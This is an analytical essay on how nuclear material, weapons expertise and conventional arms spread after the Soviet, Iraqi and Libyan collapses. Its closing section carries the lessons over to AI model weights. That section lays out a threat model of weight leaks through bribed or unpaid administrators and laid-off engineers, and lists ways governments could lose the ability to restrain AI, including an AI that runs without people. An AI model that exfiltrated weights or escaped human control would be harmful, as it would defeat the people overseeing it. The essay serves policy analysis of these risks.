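Estimates of how much nuclear material was stolen differ widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counted 8.73 kilograms of uranium and plutonium stolen and recovered between 1993 and 2001, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40. The IAEA's list leaves out the thefts at Podolsk, Andreeva Guba and Sevmorput, although Russian courts convicted people for all three. Potter and Sokova reach a total close to Stanford's only by including 18.5 kilograms that workers in the Chelyabinsk region allegedly planned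 to steal in 1998 but never removed. Some Russian researchers suspect that the local security service invented that plot to impress Moscow. There are similar doubts about the St Petersburg case, because nobody has found a record of a prosecution.

Reported thefts then fell sharply. A Russian deputy minister counted 21 attempts from 1991 to 1994 and two from 1995 to 1999. Better security could explain the drop, but smugglers may also have become better at avoiding detection. American intelligence agencies thought the problem persisted. In 2002, the Director of Central Intelligence told Congress that undetected smuggling had occurred, but that the agencies could not estimate how much.

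Stolen uranium also stays usable for years, so it can surface long after the theft. In February 2006, police in Georgia arrested a Russian smuggler and several accomplices in a sting and seized 79.5 grams of uranium, which the IAEA lists as 89 percent enriched. The smugglers said they could deliver two or three kilograms more. A relative who had been a customs officer had helped them get past the radiation detectors at the border. *100 Grams (and Counting…)* (Bronner, 2008) describes the case, and its preface cites signs that the uranium may have left a Siberian fuel factory as early as 2000. If thieves can wait that long, a few years of poor security may keep producing smuggling cases well after the guards have returned.

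### The missing uranium at Sukhumi

In one case on Potter and Sokova's list, thieves apparently got away with the uranium. It disappeared from the Vekua Physics and Technology Institute in Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, a region that broke away from Georgia. German specialists had worked there on the Soviet atomic bomb after the Second World War, and their Soviet successors designed small reactors for satellites and remote places.

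War between Georgia and Abkhaz separatists began in 1992. When Georgian troops fought their way back into Sukhumi, staff patrolled the institute to protect its equipment from looters, according to The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation*. The separatists captured the city in 1993, and the Georgian scientists fled. Many of their colleagues later emigrated to Israel, the United States and Germany.

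An inventory from 1992 recorded up to two kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Outsiders could not check on it until December 1997, when inspectors from Russia's atomic energy ministry returned and found the site abandoned and the uranium missing. The thieves could have acted at any time in those five years, so investigators had very little evidence to work with. Potter first reported the loss in 1998, after interviewing Georgian and Russian officials and IAEA experts.

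The accounts since then conflict:

- In May 2001 an IAEA mission also found no highly enriched uranium at the institute.
- That same month Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, said that only 655 grams had gone missing and that it had turned up in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was just his own laboratory's share, and that the institute might have held two kilograms or more. Poland has never confirmed finding any, and Georgia had not reported a loss to the IAEA.
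- In June 2005 diplomats told the news agency Reuters that about one kilogram of uranium and perhaps nine of plutonium were missing, according to Charbonneau, in *UN to assess Georgia amid atomic security concerns*. A Russian official denied the uranium loss.
- In September 2005 IAEA experts spent two days in Sukhumi. Bellona (2005), an environmental group, carried a report based on the Russian agency ITAR-TASS that all the materials were intact and none had disappeared.

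These findings may be consistent. Inspectors can confirm that everything on a current list is still in the store, even if uranium vanished before anyone drew up that list. The 1992 inventory and two searches that found nothing seem stronger evidence than a news agency's summary of a two-day visit. Some uranium probably disappeared, though nobody has established how much or who took it.

### Project Sapphire and the slow work in Russia

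The poorly protected Ulba Metallurgical Plant near Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, held about 300 times as much uranium, but the outcome was much better. The uranium was meant for submarine reactors. The Soviet navy had ended that programme years earlier, and Kazakh officials discovered the material only after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The American government learned of the enriched uranium at Kazakhstan's Ulba Metallurgical Plant in autumn 1993, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). Andy Weber, an American diplomat, and an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee went to inspect it the following March, and the National Security Archive has published photographs from the visit. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, tests confirmed that it was 90 percent uranium-235, and a team of 31 Americans arrived in secret in October 1994 to pack it. They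 worked 12-hour shifts, six days a week, for four weeks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that they arrived before sunrise and left after sunset so that nobody in the town would notice. The uranium left for Oak Ridge on 21 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the amount at 581 kilograms and notes that Kazakhstan's president initiated the project and that Russia knew about it.

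There were worrying signs even here. Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* reports that the Americans removed more uranium than the plant had declared and, while repacking it, found empty canisters with Tehran addresses.

Removal worked because once the uranium was in Tennessee, Kazakhstan no longer had to count it, lock it up or pay anyone to guard it. But the operation needed a government that controlled the site and wanted the material gone. Sukhumi had no government that other states recognised. Russia intended to keep its uranium, so the Americans could only help protect it where it was.

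Securing the material went slowly. Until January 1995, the Russian atomic energy ministry refused to let Americans into any site with weapons-usable material. By the end of the 1995 budget year, the Pentagon's programme, part of the Nunn-Lugar effort, had set aside $59 million for material security in four countries but spent about $4 million. A second programme moved faster by letting American laboratories contract directly with Russian institutes, without a formal agreement between governments. It spent $14 million of its $17 million in two years.

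In 1996 the Energy Department expected to finish securing Russia's nuclear material by 2002, for $400 million. GAO found that by February 2001 the department had installed complete security systems for 14 percent of the 603 tonnes of material and partial systems for another 18 percent. Russia still kept the Americans out of 104 buildings. The department now expected to pay for upkeep until 2020 and the program's total cost to reach $2.2 billion.

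Some of the new protection worked without anyone's attention. At Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, the programme laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. The blocks would slow a thief even with no guards present. Electronic systems failed more easily. According to Bunn, networks of alarms and cameras went dead at some sites because nobody had paid the electricity bill, and guards elsewhere cut the cables because they were tired of false alarms. GAO's auditors found a gate open and unattended at one building because the staff thought its combination lock was too much trouble. Six years later, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported further progress but continuing uncertainty about whether Russia would maintain the equipment.

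### Paying the scientists

Physical security at nuclear sites could not stop weapons scientists from taking jobs abroad. Early American estimates put the number of specialists of concern at around 500, on the theory that only a few people could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, argues that this was far too low because countries that wanted such weapons mostly had leaders already and were looking for engineers and technicians with practical experience. On that basis he counts 60,000 people: 30,000 from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from chemical and biological work.

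The main response was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which a group of governments set up in 1992. It gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research, such as vaccine development or the treatment of radioactive waste. Over about 17 years it spent over $850 million funding more than 2,700 projects and some 76,000 scientists, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. That is about $11,000 per scientist for the whole period, although some of the money paid for equipment and travel.

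Western projects of this kind usually ran for one or two years, because everyone expected the Russian economy to recover quickly. Cynics called them bribery that nobody could keep up. Schweitzer concedes that the cynics were partly right, since many projects ended with the first grant because neither the Russian government nor private companies would take over the cost.

In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the centre, and officials later set the withdrawal for 2015. Russian security agencies had long suspected the centre of helping foreign spies. The Russian government also thought the centre's work was finished, since most of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and state funding had improved.

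For years, nobody had much evidence on whether the grants worked. Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber then surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) found that a fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state (the survey named Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea).

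The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12 percent of scientists with Western grants were willing to go, compared with 25 percent of those without. Ball concluded that "the programs work." Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues.

The gap is large, but the grants were not assigned at random, and scientists who won them may already have had better prospects and closer ties to the West. The published percentages also do not quite match. If half the sample had grants, rates of 12 and 25 percent should average about 18.5, but the overall figure was 21. Perhaps some people did not answer every question, or the researchers adjusted the comparison. Two other limits matter more. The atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed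 the core of the nuclear weapons complex, and the American programme that funded the grants also paid for the survey. The survey is still the closest evidence available on whether paying AI engineers would help in a similar collapse.

Far fewer scientists went abroad than said they might. A fifth of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists would be 12,000 people, but the mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 never happened, even though senior scientists were earning less than $50 a month. He writes that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen inside Russia. He also relays reports that Middle Eastern countries had approached physicists in Moscow who were ready to repair video recorders to survive. The physicists said they had turned the offers down, though they might have said this even if they had accepted. Considering a job is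 much easier than moving a family to North Korea, and the survey asked about work in a scientist's own field, which need not have meant weapons.

Knowledge is harder to track and recover than warheads or uranium. An inventory can show that a warhead is missing, and recovering it undoes the loss. A theft of uranium may go unnoticed, and finding some of it doesn't reveal how much is still missing. A scientist who passes on knowledge still has it, so no inventory can detect the transfer, and nobody can take the knowledge back from the people who learned it. But it spreads slowly, because much of it comes from years of practice and can't be taught in a week's visit. A bomb designer also needs uranium to build a bomb, so guarding the uranium limited the harm that a departing physicist could do.

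## Unguarded weapons in Iraq and Libya

Guards stayed at most Soviet nuclear sites, even when they were cold and unpaid. But when Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003, Iraqi soldiers left weapons depots all over the country, and hardly anyone replaced them. Something similar happened in Libya in 2011, when rebels fought Muammar Qaddafi's army and took over its stores. The depots held rifles, shells, rockets, mines, explosives and thousands of anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry and fire. Foreign governments worried a great deal about the missiles, but the ordinary shells and guns did far more harm.

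### Why nobody guarded Iraq's depots

Iraq had spread hundreds of thousands of tons of munitions around the country, and American estimates of the total before the invasion differed by a factor of five. In September 2003 the general in charge of US forces in the region told senators that he had never been anywhere with more ammunition, and that it was "all not securable".

GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) explains how looters got to Iraq's munitions. American planners wanted to take Baghdad by speed and surprise, so they did not send an overwhelming force like the one in the 1991 Gulf War. Commanders who came to a depot on the way had to choose between leaving soldiers there and keeping them for the advance. The other priority was to find chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of them. The Army's instructions for searching suspect sites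 did not require soldiers to secure a site if they found only conventional munitions.

The planners also expected the Iraqi army to guard the weapons. They assumed that whole units would surrender together and then "provide internal security", which would have kept soldiers at the depots on their own bases. Instead, most units broke up. On 23 May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body running the country, formally dissolved the army. Looting had begun about six weeks earlier, so the order can't have caused the first losses, but it must have made it harder to call the old guards back.

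GAO found no fallback plan in case these assumptions were wrong. The Pentagon did not set up an office for captured munitions until July 2003. It awarded contracts for a central clearance programme in August, and demolitions under the programme began in September, five months after Baghdad fell.

Guarding the depots was harder than finding them. On 9 May 2003 a Human Rights Watch researcher found people looting the Second Military College, on the road from Baghdad to Baquba, which held hundreds of rocket warheads, each containing 26 kilograms of high explosive. The researcher took photographs and exact coordinates to the American authorities in Baghdad and went back to them over the following days to report that the looting was continuing, but no troops came. In Basra, civilians were looting 20 containers of shells and rockets less than a kilometre from a British headquarters. American and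 British officers said they did not have enough soldiers.

Some of the people who looted Iraq's weapons sites had probably once guarded them. An American assessment from April to June 2003 found that looters had concentrated on the storage areas of Republican Guard garrisons and emptied them thoroughly, which suggested organised groups with help from Iraqi soldiers. In early 2004 officials reviewed 401 sites and rated most of them as having low vulnerability because they were abandoned or looters had already taken everything.

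The thefts went on for years. Insurgents, residents and local officials took weapons from one depot over six months, while other Iraqis had a contract to dispose of its munitions. In early 2006 local people heard a rumour that the authorities were about to clear an old store, so they stole its rockets and mortars first.

Insurgents turned the looted shells and explosives into roadside bombs, which by 2005 had caused about half of all American combat casualties in Iraq and were killing hundreds of Iraqis. The Defense Department spent about $4.9 billion between 2004 and 2006 on countering such bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, several times the roughly $1 billion that the clearance programme had received.

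### The explosives at Al Qaqaa

The best-known loss was at Al Qaqaa, a munitions complex south of Baghdad. Before the war, the IAEA had documented hundreds of tons of high explosives there and put seals on the bunkers that held the most sensitive type, because it can set off a nuclear weapon.

GAO writes that thieves and looters took the explosives after 9 April 2003, the day Baghdad fell. Its wording closely follows a letter that Iraqi officials sent to the IAEA in October 2004, so it doesn't independently confirm the date. The loss became public about a week before that year's American presidential election, and its timing mattered politically because American troops could hardly have protected explosives that were gone before they arrived. Pentagon officials suggested that Saddam's government might have moved them.

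The best evidence against this is footage that a Minnesota television crew shot on 18 April 2003 while travelling with American soldiers. It shows the soldiers in bunkers at the site with containers of explosives, and what looked like an IAEA seal on one of the doors. So at least some of the explosives were probably still there nine days after Baghdad fell. The footage doesn't show how much was left, so both sides could be partly right. Human Rights Watch had no information about Al Qaqaa itself, but its researchers had seen the same kind of looting elsewhere.

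The seals could not have prevented any of this. A seal lets an inspector see whether somebody has opened a door, and the inspectors had left Iraq before the invasion.

### What Islamic State captured in 2014

Iraq lost control of its weapons again in June 2014, when the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city, and many of the soldiers defending it fled. Iraq's prime minister said the next year that the army had lost 2,300 Humvee armoured vehicles in Mosul alone. This time the state survived in Baghdad, but it still lost the depots in Mosul. The new army's weapons were also more modern than many of those that looters had taken in 2003.

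Captured army stocks were only part of Islamic State's arsenal. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that uses markings to trace weapons recovered in war zones, found that the group also had weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought for rebels in Syria. One anti-tank weapon had reached the group within two months of leaving its factory. Without this tracing, investigators could easily have assumed that all the group's weapons came from Mosul.

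### Who took Libya's weapons

Libya's weapons depots were exposed even before the war. Marsh (2017) suggests in *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* that Qaddafi scattered them across the country so that he could arm militias and the general population after an invasion. The regular army had only about 76,000 people, but at the start of 2011 the government controlled between 400,000 and one million firearms, mostly Kalashnikovs. Few civilians owned a firearm. The often-repeated figure of 20 million small arms doesn't seem to be based on any study.

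Rebels overran Libya's eastern depots early in 2011. According to Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* (2015), they seized tens of thousands of weapons and munitions and left thousands more in abandoned stores. Photographs from several depots show missile tubes and batteries lying among crates and rubbish, and weapons were left like this until at least September. NATO aircraft bombed dozens of the stores and destroyed some of the contents.

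The war ended in October, but the groups that had won it kept the weapons. The most detailed account of what followed is the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2014), by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which the Security Council had set up to monitor an arms embargo. Three years after the uprising, civilians and independent armed groups still held most of the country's weapons. The government relied on some of these groups for public security, and brigades ran most border posts. In December 2013 the Libyan parliament made it a crime to possess weapons, but nobody enforced the law.

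Weapons disappeared even from the government's own stores. In August 2013 armed men raided a military camp, and the United States later confirmed that equipment it had given to Libya was missing. Members of the security forces reportedly sold their service pistols, which fetched 2,000 to 5,000 dinars as many people wanted one for protection. In November 2013 an explosion at an ammunition store in the south, apparently set off by looters, killed 40 people.

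### What the UN investigators could trace

The panel wrote that it was pursuing leads on weapons transfers from Libya to 14 countries. These leads were allegations, some of them left over from the year before, and the panel could confirm only a few.

To trace a weapon, the investigators photograph its markings and compare its lot and serial numbers with those on weapons in Libya. They then ask the country that made it who bought it. In May 2013, a journalist photographed an anti-tank missile system with serial number 450 in Idlib, Syria. Russia confirmed that it had exported the system to Libya in 2000. The panel had already found number 449 on the Letfallah II, a ship that Lebanon intercepted in April 2012 carrying weapons loaded in the Libyan port of Misrata.

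In most cases the evidence was less complete. Belgium's archives did not cover some of the ammunition the panel asked about, and Niger had not recorded the serial number of a suspicious rifle. The panel considered Algeria, Chad, Egypt and Nigeria especially important, but none of them let it examine the weapons they had seized.

| Destination | Best evidence in the 2014 report | What remained uncertain |
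|---|---|---|
| Mali | Russia confirmed delivering two rifles to Libya between 2005 and 2008, and France traced two anti-aircraft missiles | Some older items may have arrived during rebellions in the 1990s |
| Syria | Russia confirmed exporting the anti-tank system to Libya | The total quantity, and whether Libyan officials took part |
| Tunisia | A missile tube had a lot number that investigators also found in Libya | The manufacturing country had not yet confirmed who bought it |
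| Niger | One rifle from suicide attacks in May 2013 was probably Libyan | Russia and Poland had not yet answered tracing requests |
| Central African Republic | Mortar rounds and a missile tube matched Libyan stocks | Qaddafi may have supplied them decades earlier |
| Somalia | Ammunition crates had the same lot numbers as crates in Libya | Nobody knew when they had left |
| Chad | Officials reported seizing about 30 anti-aircraft missiles | The panel never saw them |
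| Egypt and Gaza | Officials and newspapers described large seizures | Egypt did not answer requests for a briefing |
| Nigeria | Sources in neighbouring countries thought trafficking was likely | Nigeria did not answer requests for a visit |

The traffickers mostly used old smuggling routes. Weapons for Mali crossed the desert through Niger or Algeria, sometimes via Tunisia. Those for Syria went by ship or plane to Turkey and then overland. In Egypt, smugglers drove from the Libyan border through empty desert to the Sinai peninsula. One Bedouin smuggler said Palestinians in Gaza had already paid for most of what passed through.

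Marsh distinguishes between groups that obtained new kinds of weapons and groups that only obtained more of the kinds they already had. In Mali and Sinai, fighters acquired heavy weapons that had been scarce or unavailable. Some clans in Sinai mounted 14.5-millimetre anti-aircraft guns on pick-up trucks and claimed they could outgun the Egyptian army. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, already had most of the kinds of weapons available from Libya. Syrian rebels had other suppliers but were short of ammunition, and Libyan shipments probably helped with that. In Nigeria, the jihadist group Boko Haram had captured so many weapons from the police and army that any Libyan ones may have made little difference.

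### The portable missiles

The fear about missiles came largely from an estimate that the head of the US Africa Command gave Congress in April 2011, that Libya might have had as many as 20,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles before the war. Officials later explained that he meant major components. To shoot at a plane, someone needs a missile in its launch tube, a battery, and a gripstock, which is the reusable handle and trigger. Armies usually buy several missiles for each gripstock.

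Small Arms Survey obtained two inventories that support a figure of about 18,000 missiles, but both count all deliveries since the 1970s. By 2011 Libya had fired some in training, used some in combat and passed others on. NATO bombing, rebels and collection teams reduced the stockpile further. In 2013 a British official estimated that between 3,000 and 12,000 were still missing, a wide range that mostly reflects how poor the records were.

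All but four of the 17,546 missiles in the more detailed inventory were Strela-2Ms, a Soviet design from around 1970, or copies from Bulgaria, Poland and Yugoslavia. The other four were newer Pakistani missiles, for which nobody found a launcher. Reports that Libya had advanced Russian Igla-S missiles for portable use seem to have begun when people saw crates of missiles made for a vehicle-mounted launcher. According to Russian officials, those missiles don't fit a portable gripstock.

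The evidence on the missiles' condition conflicts. They had an estimated shelf life of 10 to 20 years, and most were well past it. Specialists examined 499 launch tubes in 2012 and 2013 and found about a quarter of them wrecked. But American contractors thought many of the missiles they saw in 2011 looked excellent, and foreign experts who tested some components found they still worked. Nobody has published how many they tested, or which parts. A reasonable guess is that an unknown but substantial share could still fly in 2011, and that few buyers could tell which.

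By 2014 the UN panel had linked 24 launch tubes, eight separately listed missiles, 29 batteries and four gripstocks found in four countries to Libyan stocks. These counts are a minimum, because other governments claimed seizures that outsiders could not check. The low number of gripstocks suggests that they were in short supply. Rebels also posed for photographs with launch tubes held upside down and no gripstock attached. One was aiming at soldiers on the ground, although the missile cannot hit ground targets.

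In the four years after the looting, nobody documented a missile attack on an airliner in North Africa. The only confirmed successful missile attack on any aircraft in the region was in January 2014, when militants in Sinai shot down an Egyptian military helicopter and killed five soldiers. The missile was probably an Igla, a type that Libya is not known to have owned in portable form.

Old shoulder-fired missiles have a poor record. In the 1980s, Afghan fighters hit their targets with about three percent of those they fired. In 2002, two missed an Israeli airliner carrying 271 people, and in 2003 one badly damaged a cargo plane over Iraq, but the pilot landed it. Many Libyan commanders also had reason to be cautious because their own families flew on Libyan airlines.

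Newer missiles might have led to a much worse outcome. By 2014, armed groups in Iraq and Syria had dozens of recent Russian and Chinese models, and Iraq's government was importing more while Islamic State was seizing government weapons. Small Arms Survey considered these newer missiles a potentially greater danger to aircraft in North Africa than anything left in Libya's depots.

### Collecting and buying back

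Iraq had lost thousands of the same sort of missile, and the occupying authorities tried to buy them back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* cites a count of 317 missiles collected from May to October 2003. More than 200 missiles came from one man in Dohuk, in northern Iraq, who had bought them from other Iraqis and sold them to American soldiers for $250 each. Dealers like him help a buy-back by finding the weapons. But insurgents wanted missiles to fire at helicopters and were unlikely to sell them for $250. In November 2004 American military intelligence thought 4,000 were still missing, and raised its estimate of the number on the world's black market from 2,000 to 6,000.

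The recovery of ordinary munitions was larger and much more expensive. By late 2006 the clearance programme and the military together had accounted for more than 417,000 tons. GAO could say only that somewhere between thousands and millions of tons might still be missing. It recommended a survey of unsecured munitions across Iraq. According to GAO's later record, the Defense Department refused, saying that a thorough survey was not feasible.

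In Libya, multinational teams had secured or accounted for roughly 5,000 missiles and components by 2012, while the country was fairly calm. In July 2014 fighting forced the UN to evacuate all its staff, and after that even the panel's investigators could not get back in. Both countries had a short period after the collapse when outsiders could move around and the loot had not yet travelled far, but in Iraq the Americans had no programme for most of that period.

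### Libyan weapons and the war in Mali

Libyan weapons probably mattered most in Mali. During and after the 2011 war, hundreds of fighters from the Tuareg, a people who live across the Sahara, drove home from Libya to northern Mali with heavy machine guns, mortars and anti-tank weapons. "A lot of our brothers have come back with weapons," a Tuareg spokesman said. The fighters joined local separatists and began a rebellion in January 2012. Within three months the government had lost large parts of the north.

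It is hard to say how much the weapons contributed to the rebellion, because they arrived in the same trucks as the fighters. Tuareg groups in Mali had rebelled several times before, including in the 1990s, and the returning fighters needed a separatist movement to join. But long-standing grievances cannot explain why this rebellion took so much territory so quickly. The Malian army was reportedly surprised by the rebels' firepower, and heavy machine guns on fast trucks suited desert warfare very well.

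Like Mali, Niger has a Tuareg population with a history of rebellion, and armed convoys from Libya arrived there too. In September 2011 Niger's authorities seized three of them, which were carrying former members of Qaddafi's government and large quantities of arms. No war comparable to Mali's followed. This is weak evidence that a functioning army at the border could make a difference, because Niger and Mali differed in many other ways, including how their governments treated Tuareg leaders.

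Libyan supplies mattered less once the war was under way. Malian soldiers fled and left their depots behind, and each depot the rebels captured helped them take the next. In March 2012 mutinous soldiers overthrew Mali's president, which made the army's disorder worse. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya inspected several tons of weapons that French and Malian forces had captured in 2013 and concluded that most had come from national stockpiles, mainly Mali's own. According to an analysis that Marsh cites, French troops later cut off both sources, and the fighters had to buy on regional black markets.

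The Libyan weapons probably explain much of the speed of the first attacks, but much less of why people rebelled or how the war kept going. They also caused a second failure to guard weapons, at Mali's own depots, which may have released more weapons into the war than came from Libya.

### What slowed the spread

By 2017 Marsh had concluded that the illegal arms trade from Libya was mostly regional and had declined after 2013. He had earlier shared the fear reflected in a 2013 British newspaper report, which quoted "spy chiefs" calling Libya the Tesco, or supermarket, of the illegal arms trade. Part of his evidence is press reports on 75 seized caches. These are a poor measure of volume because governments choose which seizures to announce, but the fieldwork he cites supports the same conclusion.

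Age made the missiles less dangerous because their batteries and propellant decay, but it did little to disable simpler munitions. Investigators in Mali found mortar rounds from 1974, and the bombs in Iraq used simple shells. Missing parts also gave only partial protection. A rocket without a launcher can't be used to hit a distant target, but its explosive still works, and the UN panel worried that armed groups in Mali would use such rockets in roadside bombs. Lack of training also mattered most for the missiles, since almost anybody could learn to use a rifle.

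Weight limited how the weapons could travel. A complete portable missile weighs less than 20 kilograms, but fighting a war takes heavy guns and a great deal of ammunition. These have to move by truck, and trucks can cross the Sahara in only a limited number of places. In October 2014 French troops in northern Niger intercepted six vehicles carrying several tonnes of weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, 23-millimetre cannon and 100 anti-tank rockets. The traffickers seem to have responded by using smaller convoys, which are harder to spot but carry less.

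Price probably mattered more than any of these. Libyans who expected more fighting had good reason to keep their weapons, and demand inside the country rose when civil war resumed in 2014. By 2016 a Kalashnikov cost about $1,300 there and a heavy machine gun $5,900, prices too high for a country with a surplus of weapons. By then smugglers were bringing guns into Libya. Greek authorities seized 5,000 firearms on their way there in December 2015, and Spanish authorities seized 11,400 in October 2016.

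A second UN report, *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2015), found that weapons were still reaching Libya's neighbours and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, despite high prices and demand within Libya.

Decay, weight and missing parts acted as passive safeguards, though nobody had designed them as such. The patrols and border closures were active safeguards that depended on governments outside Libya. Tunisia and Algeria could still police their side of the border, and Egypt eventually flooded smuggling tunnels into Gaza. The worst effects came where the neighbouring state was also weak. Mali's army collapsed. In Sinai, the police had fled their posts during Egypt's 2011 uprising, and a peace treaty with Israel limited the troops Egypt could send there.

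### Libyan weapons in 2026

Weapons from Libya's 2011 conflict are still in circulation fifteen years later. Global Issues' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* (2026), a reprinted UN News article, reports that they have been found in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, some of them held by extremist groups, but does not give quantities.

The embargo has done little to stop more arms from entering Libya. UN experts called it "totally ineffective" in 2021, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*. In its latest report, covering October 2024 to February 2026, the panel found continuous breaches and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible (Lester, 2026, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*).

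Libya has also become a supply route for the war in Sudan. WTOP reports that the panel found a Libyan battalion had helped move weapons, fuel and recruits through the desert town of Kufra to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The battalion belongs to the forces of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controls eastern Libya. The published accounts don't link these weapons to Qaddafi's depots. After so many years of imports, looted stock is probably a shrinking share of the weapons moving through the country.

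Peace could now release more weapons from Libya. On 30 August 2026 the country's rival eastern and western camps signed an agreement in Tripoli that could lead to elections within two years, although one of the western side's main political bodies has rejected it. A reunified army would have to disband the militias and take over their weapons. In *Libya's Arsenals Are a Blind Spot in the Tripoli Agreement* (allAfrica, 2026), Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies warns that factions might instead sell their mortars, rocket launchers and drones across the southern border. Marsh had also written in 2017 that a fall in violence could free weapons for export. The agreement has no system for collecting, marking and registering the weapons. Koné wants the UN and the Libyan parties to design one within six months and start using it before the end of 2027.

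## How model weights would spread

Libya's weapons spread more slowly because of their weight, age and missing parts. A file of model weights has no such limits. It can cross a border over the internet, and a good copy works as well in ten years as it does today. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An internet connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have, could send that much in a little over two hours.

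Some models are now bigger, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes and still fit on one drive.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company can keep serving its customers and outsiders see no change. The company also has many copies to watch. Training leaves many behind, each group of chips that answers users needs its own, and there are backups as well. Even a well-run company would find it difficult to keep an accurate list of every copy.

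### The arithmetic of a leak

In 1991, Dick Cheney gave an illustration in which the Soviets lost 1 percent of their weapons. The same rate has very different consequences for a file. Suppose 250 organisations hold copies of the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it that year is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 92 percent.

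If the 250 copies were warheads, each with the same chance of being lost, two or three would be lost on average. That would be serious, but about 99 percent of the stock would still be safe. With a model, a single leaked copy can supply everyone who wants it, even if the other 249 holders kept theirs secure.

Better security at each holder has a limited effect when there are many holders. With 250 holders, halving each one's annual risk to 0.5 percent still leaves a 71 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. To bring that chance below 10 percent, each holder would have to reduce its risk to about 0.04 percent. Cutting the number of holders from 250 to ten would have nearly the same effect without improving anyone's security. Keeping few copies is also a passive safeguard, because it leaves fewer copies to guard. But even ten holders at 1 percent a year have a 63 percent chance of at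 least one leak over a decade.

The assumption of independence is only a starting point, because holders often use the same software and contractors, and one flaw can expose many of them. If each holder's risk stays at 1 percent, these shared weaknesses make it less likely that any model leaks. In the extreme case, where all 250 holders leak together or not at all, the chance of any leak is only 1 percent. A government collapse is worse because it raises every holder's risk at once. Five holders in one country, each with a 1 percent risk, have about a 5 percent chance of at least one leak. If the government falls and each holder's risk rises to 30 percent, that chance becomes 83 percent. The 30 percent figure is invented, because nobody has measured how likely an unpaid administrator is to copy a model.

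A leaked copy of the weights can supply everyone, but it may not spread immediately. Somebody who wants to sell the weights has a good reason to keep them scarce, and an intelligence agency that stole them would probably tell no one. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to intervene while only a limited group has the weights, though it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody in the group had passed them on.

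### Who would take the weights

When a state dissolves, its laboratories and data centres may end up in several countries. Each new government would probably want the models on its territory, and some would claim to own them, as Ukraine claimed the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. These disputes would be easier to settle than Ukraine's because every government could have a complete copy, but several governments would then hold models that only one had held before. If a government instead demanded a model back, it could not confirm that the laboratory had kept no copy, whereas Russia could count the warheads that arrived by train. Researchers and administrators whose state salaries had become worthless would be the most likely to sell copies, even though they might still work in a guarded building with a recognised owner.

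If a state collapsed without a successor, most looters would take the computers for resale and might throw away the drives without knowing what was on them. Foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and armed factions with technical advisers would want the weights, but they would need an insider to tell them where to look. Insiders would have lost both their wages and police protection, so a militia could bribe a system administrator or threaten the administrator's family.

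Companies in the United States and China develop the leading models, so a collapse elsewhere would mainly expose copies in local data centres, government offices and military equipment. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, so there may be more of these copies in future. A foreign developer might be able to delete them remotely, but only while the network was still up.

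A company that fails while the state still functions is probably the most tempting target, because it may hold a leading model. The weights would be stored on its own servers and on rented ones. Its laid-off engineers would know those servers well, and their passwords might still work if nobody was left to cancel them. Competitors and foreign governments would be the obvious buyers, and in a bankruptcy creditors might also see the weights as the company's most valuable asset. Engineers who stole the weights would still risk prison, because the state could prosecute them. That risk deters an engineer with a family in the same city much more than it deters a hacking group abroad.

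### What governments could not undo

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. In August 2026 he listed 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rated how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases an AI that can run without people; training keeps getting more efficient; new methods make AI far cheaper to build, or more capable when it runs for longer |
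| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
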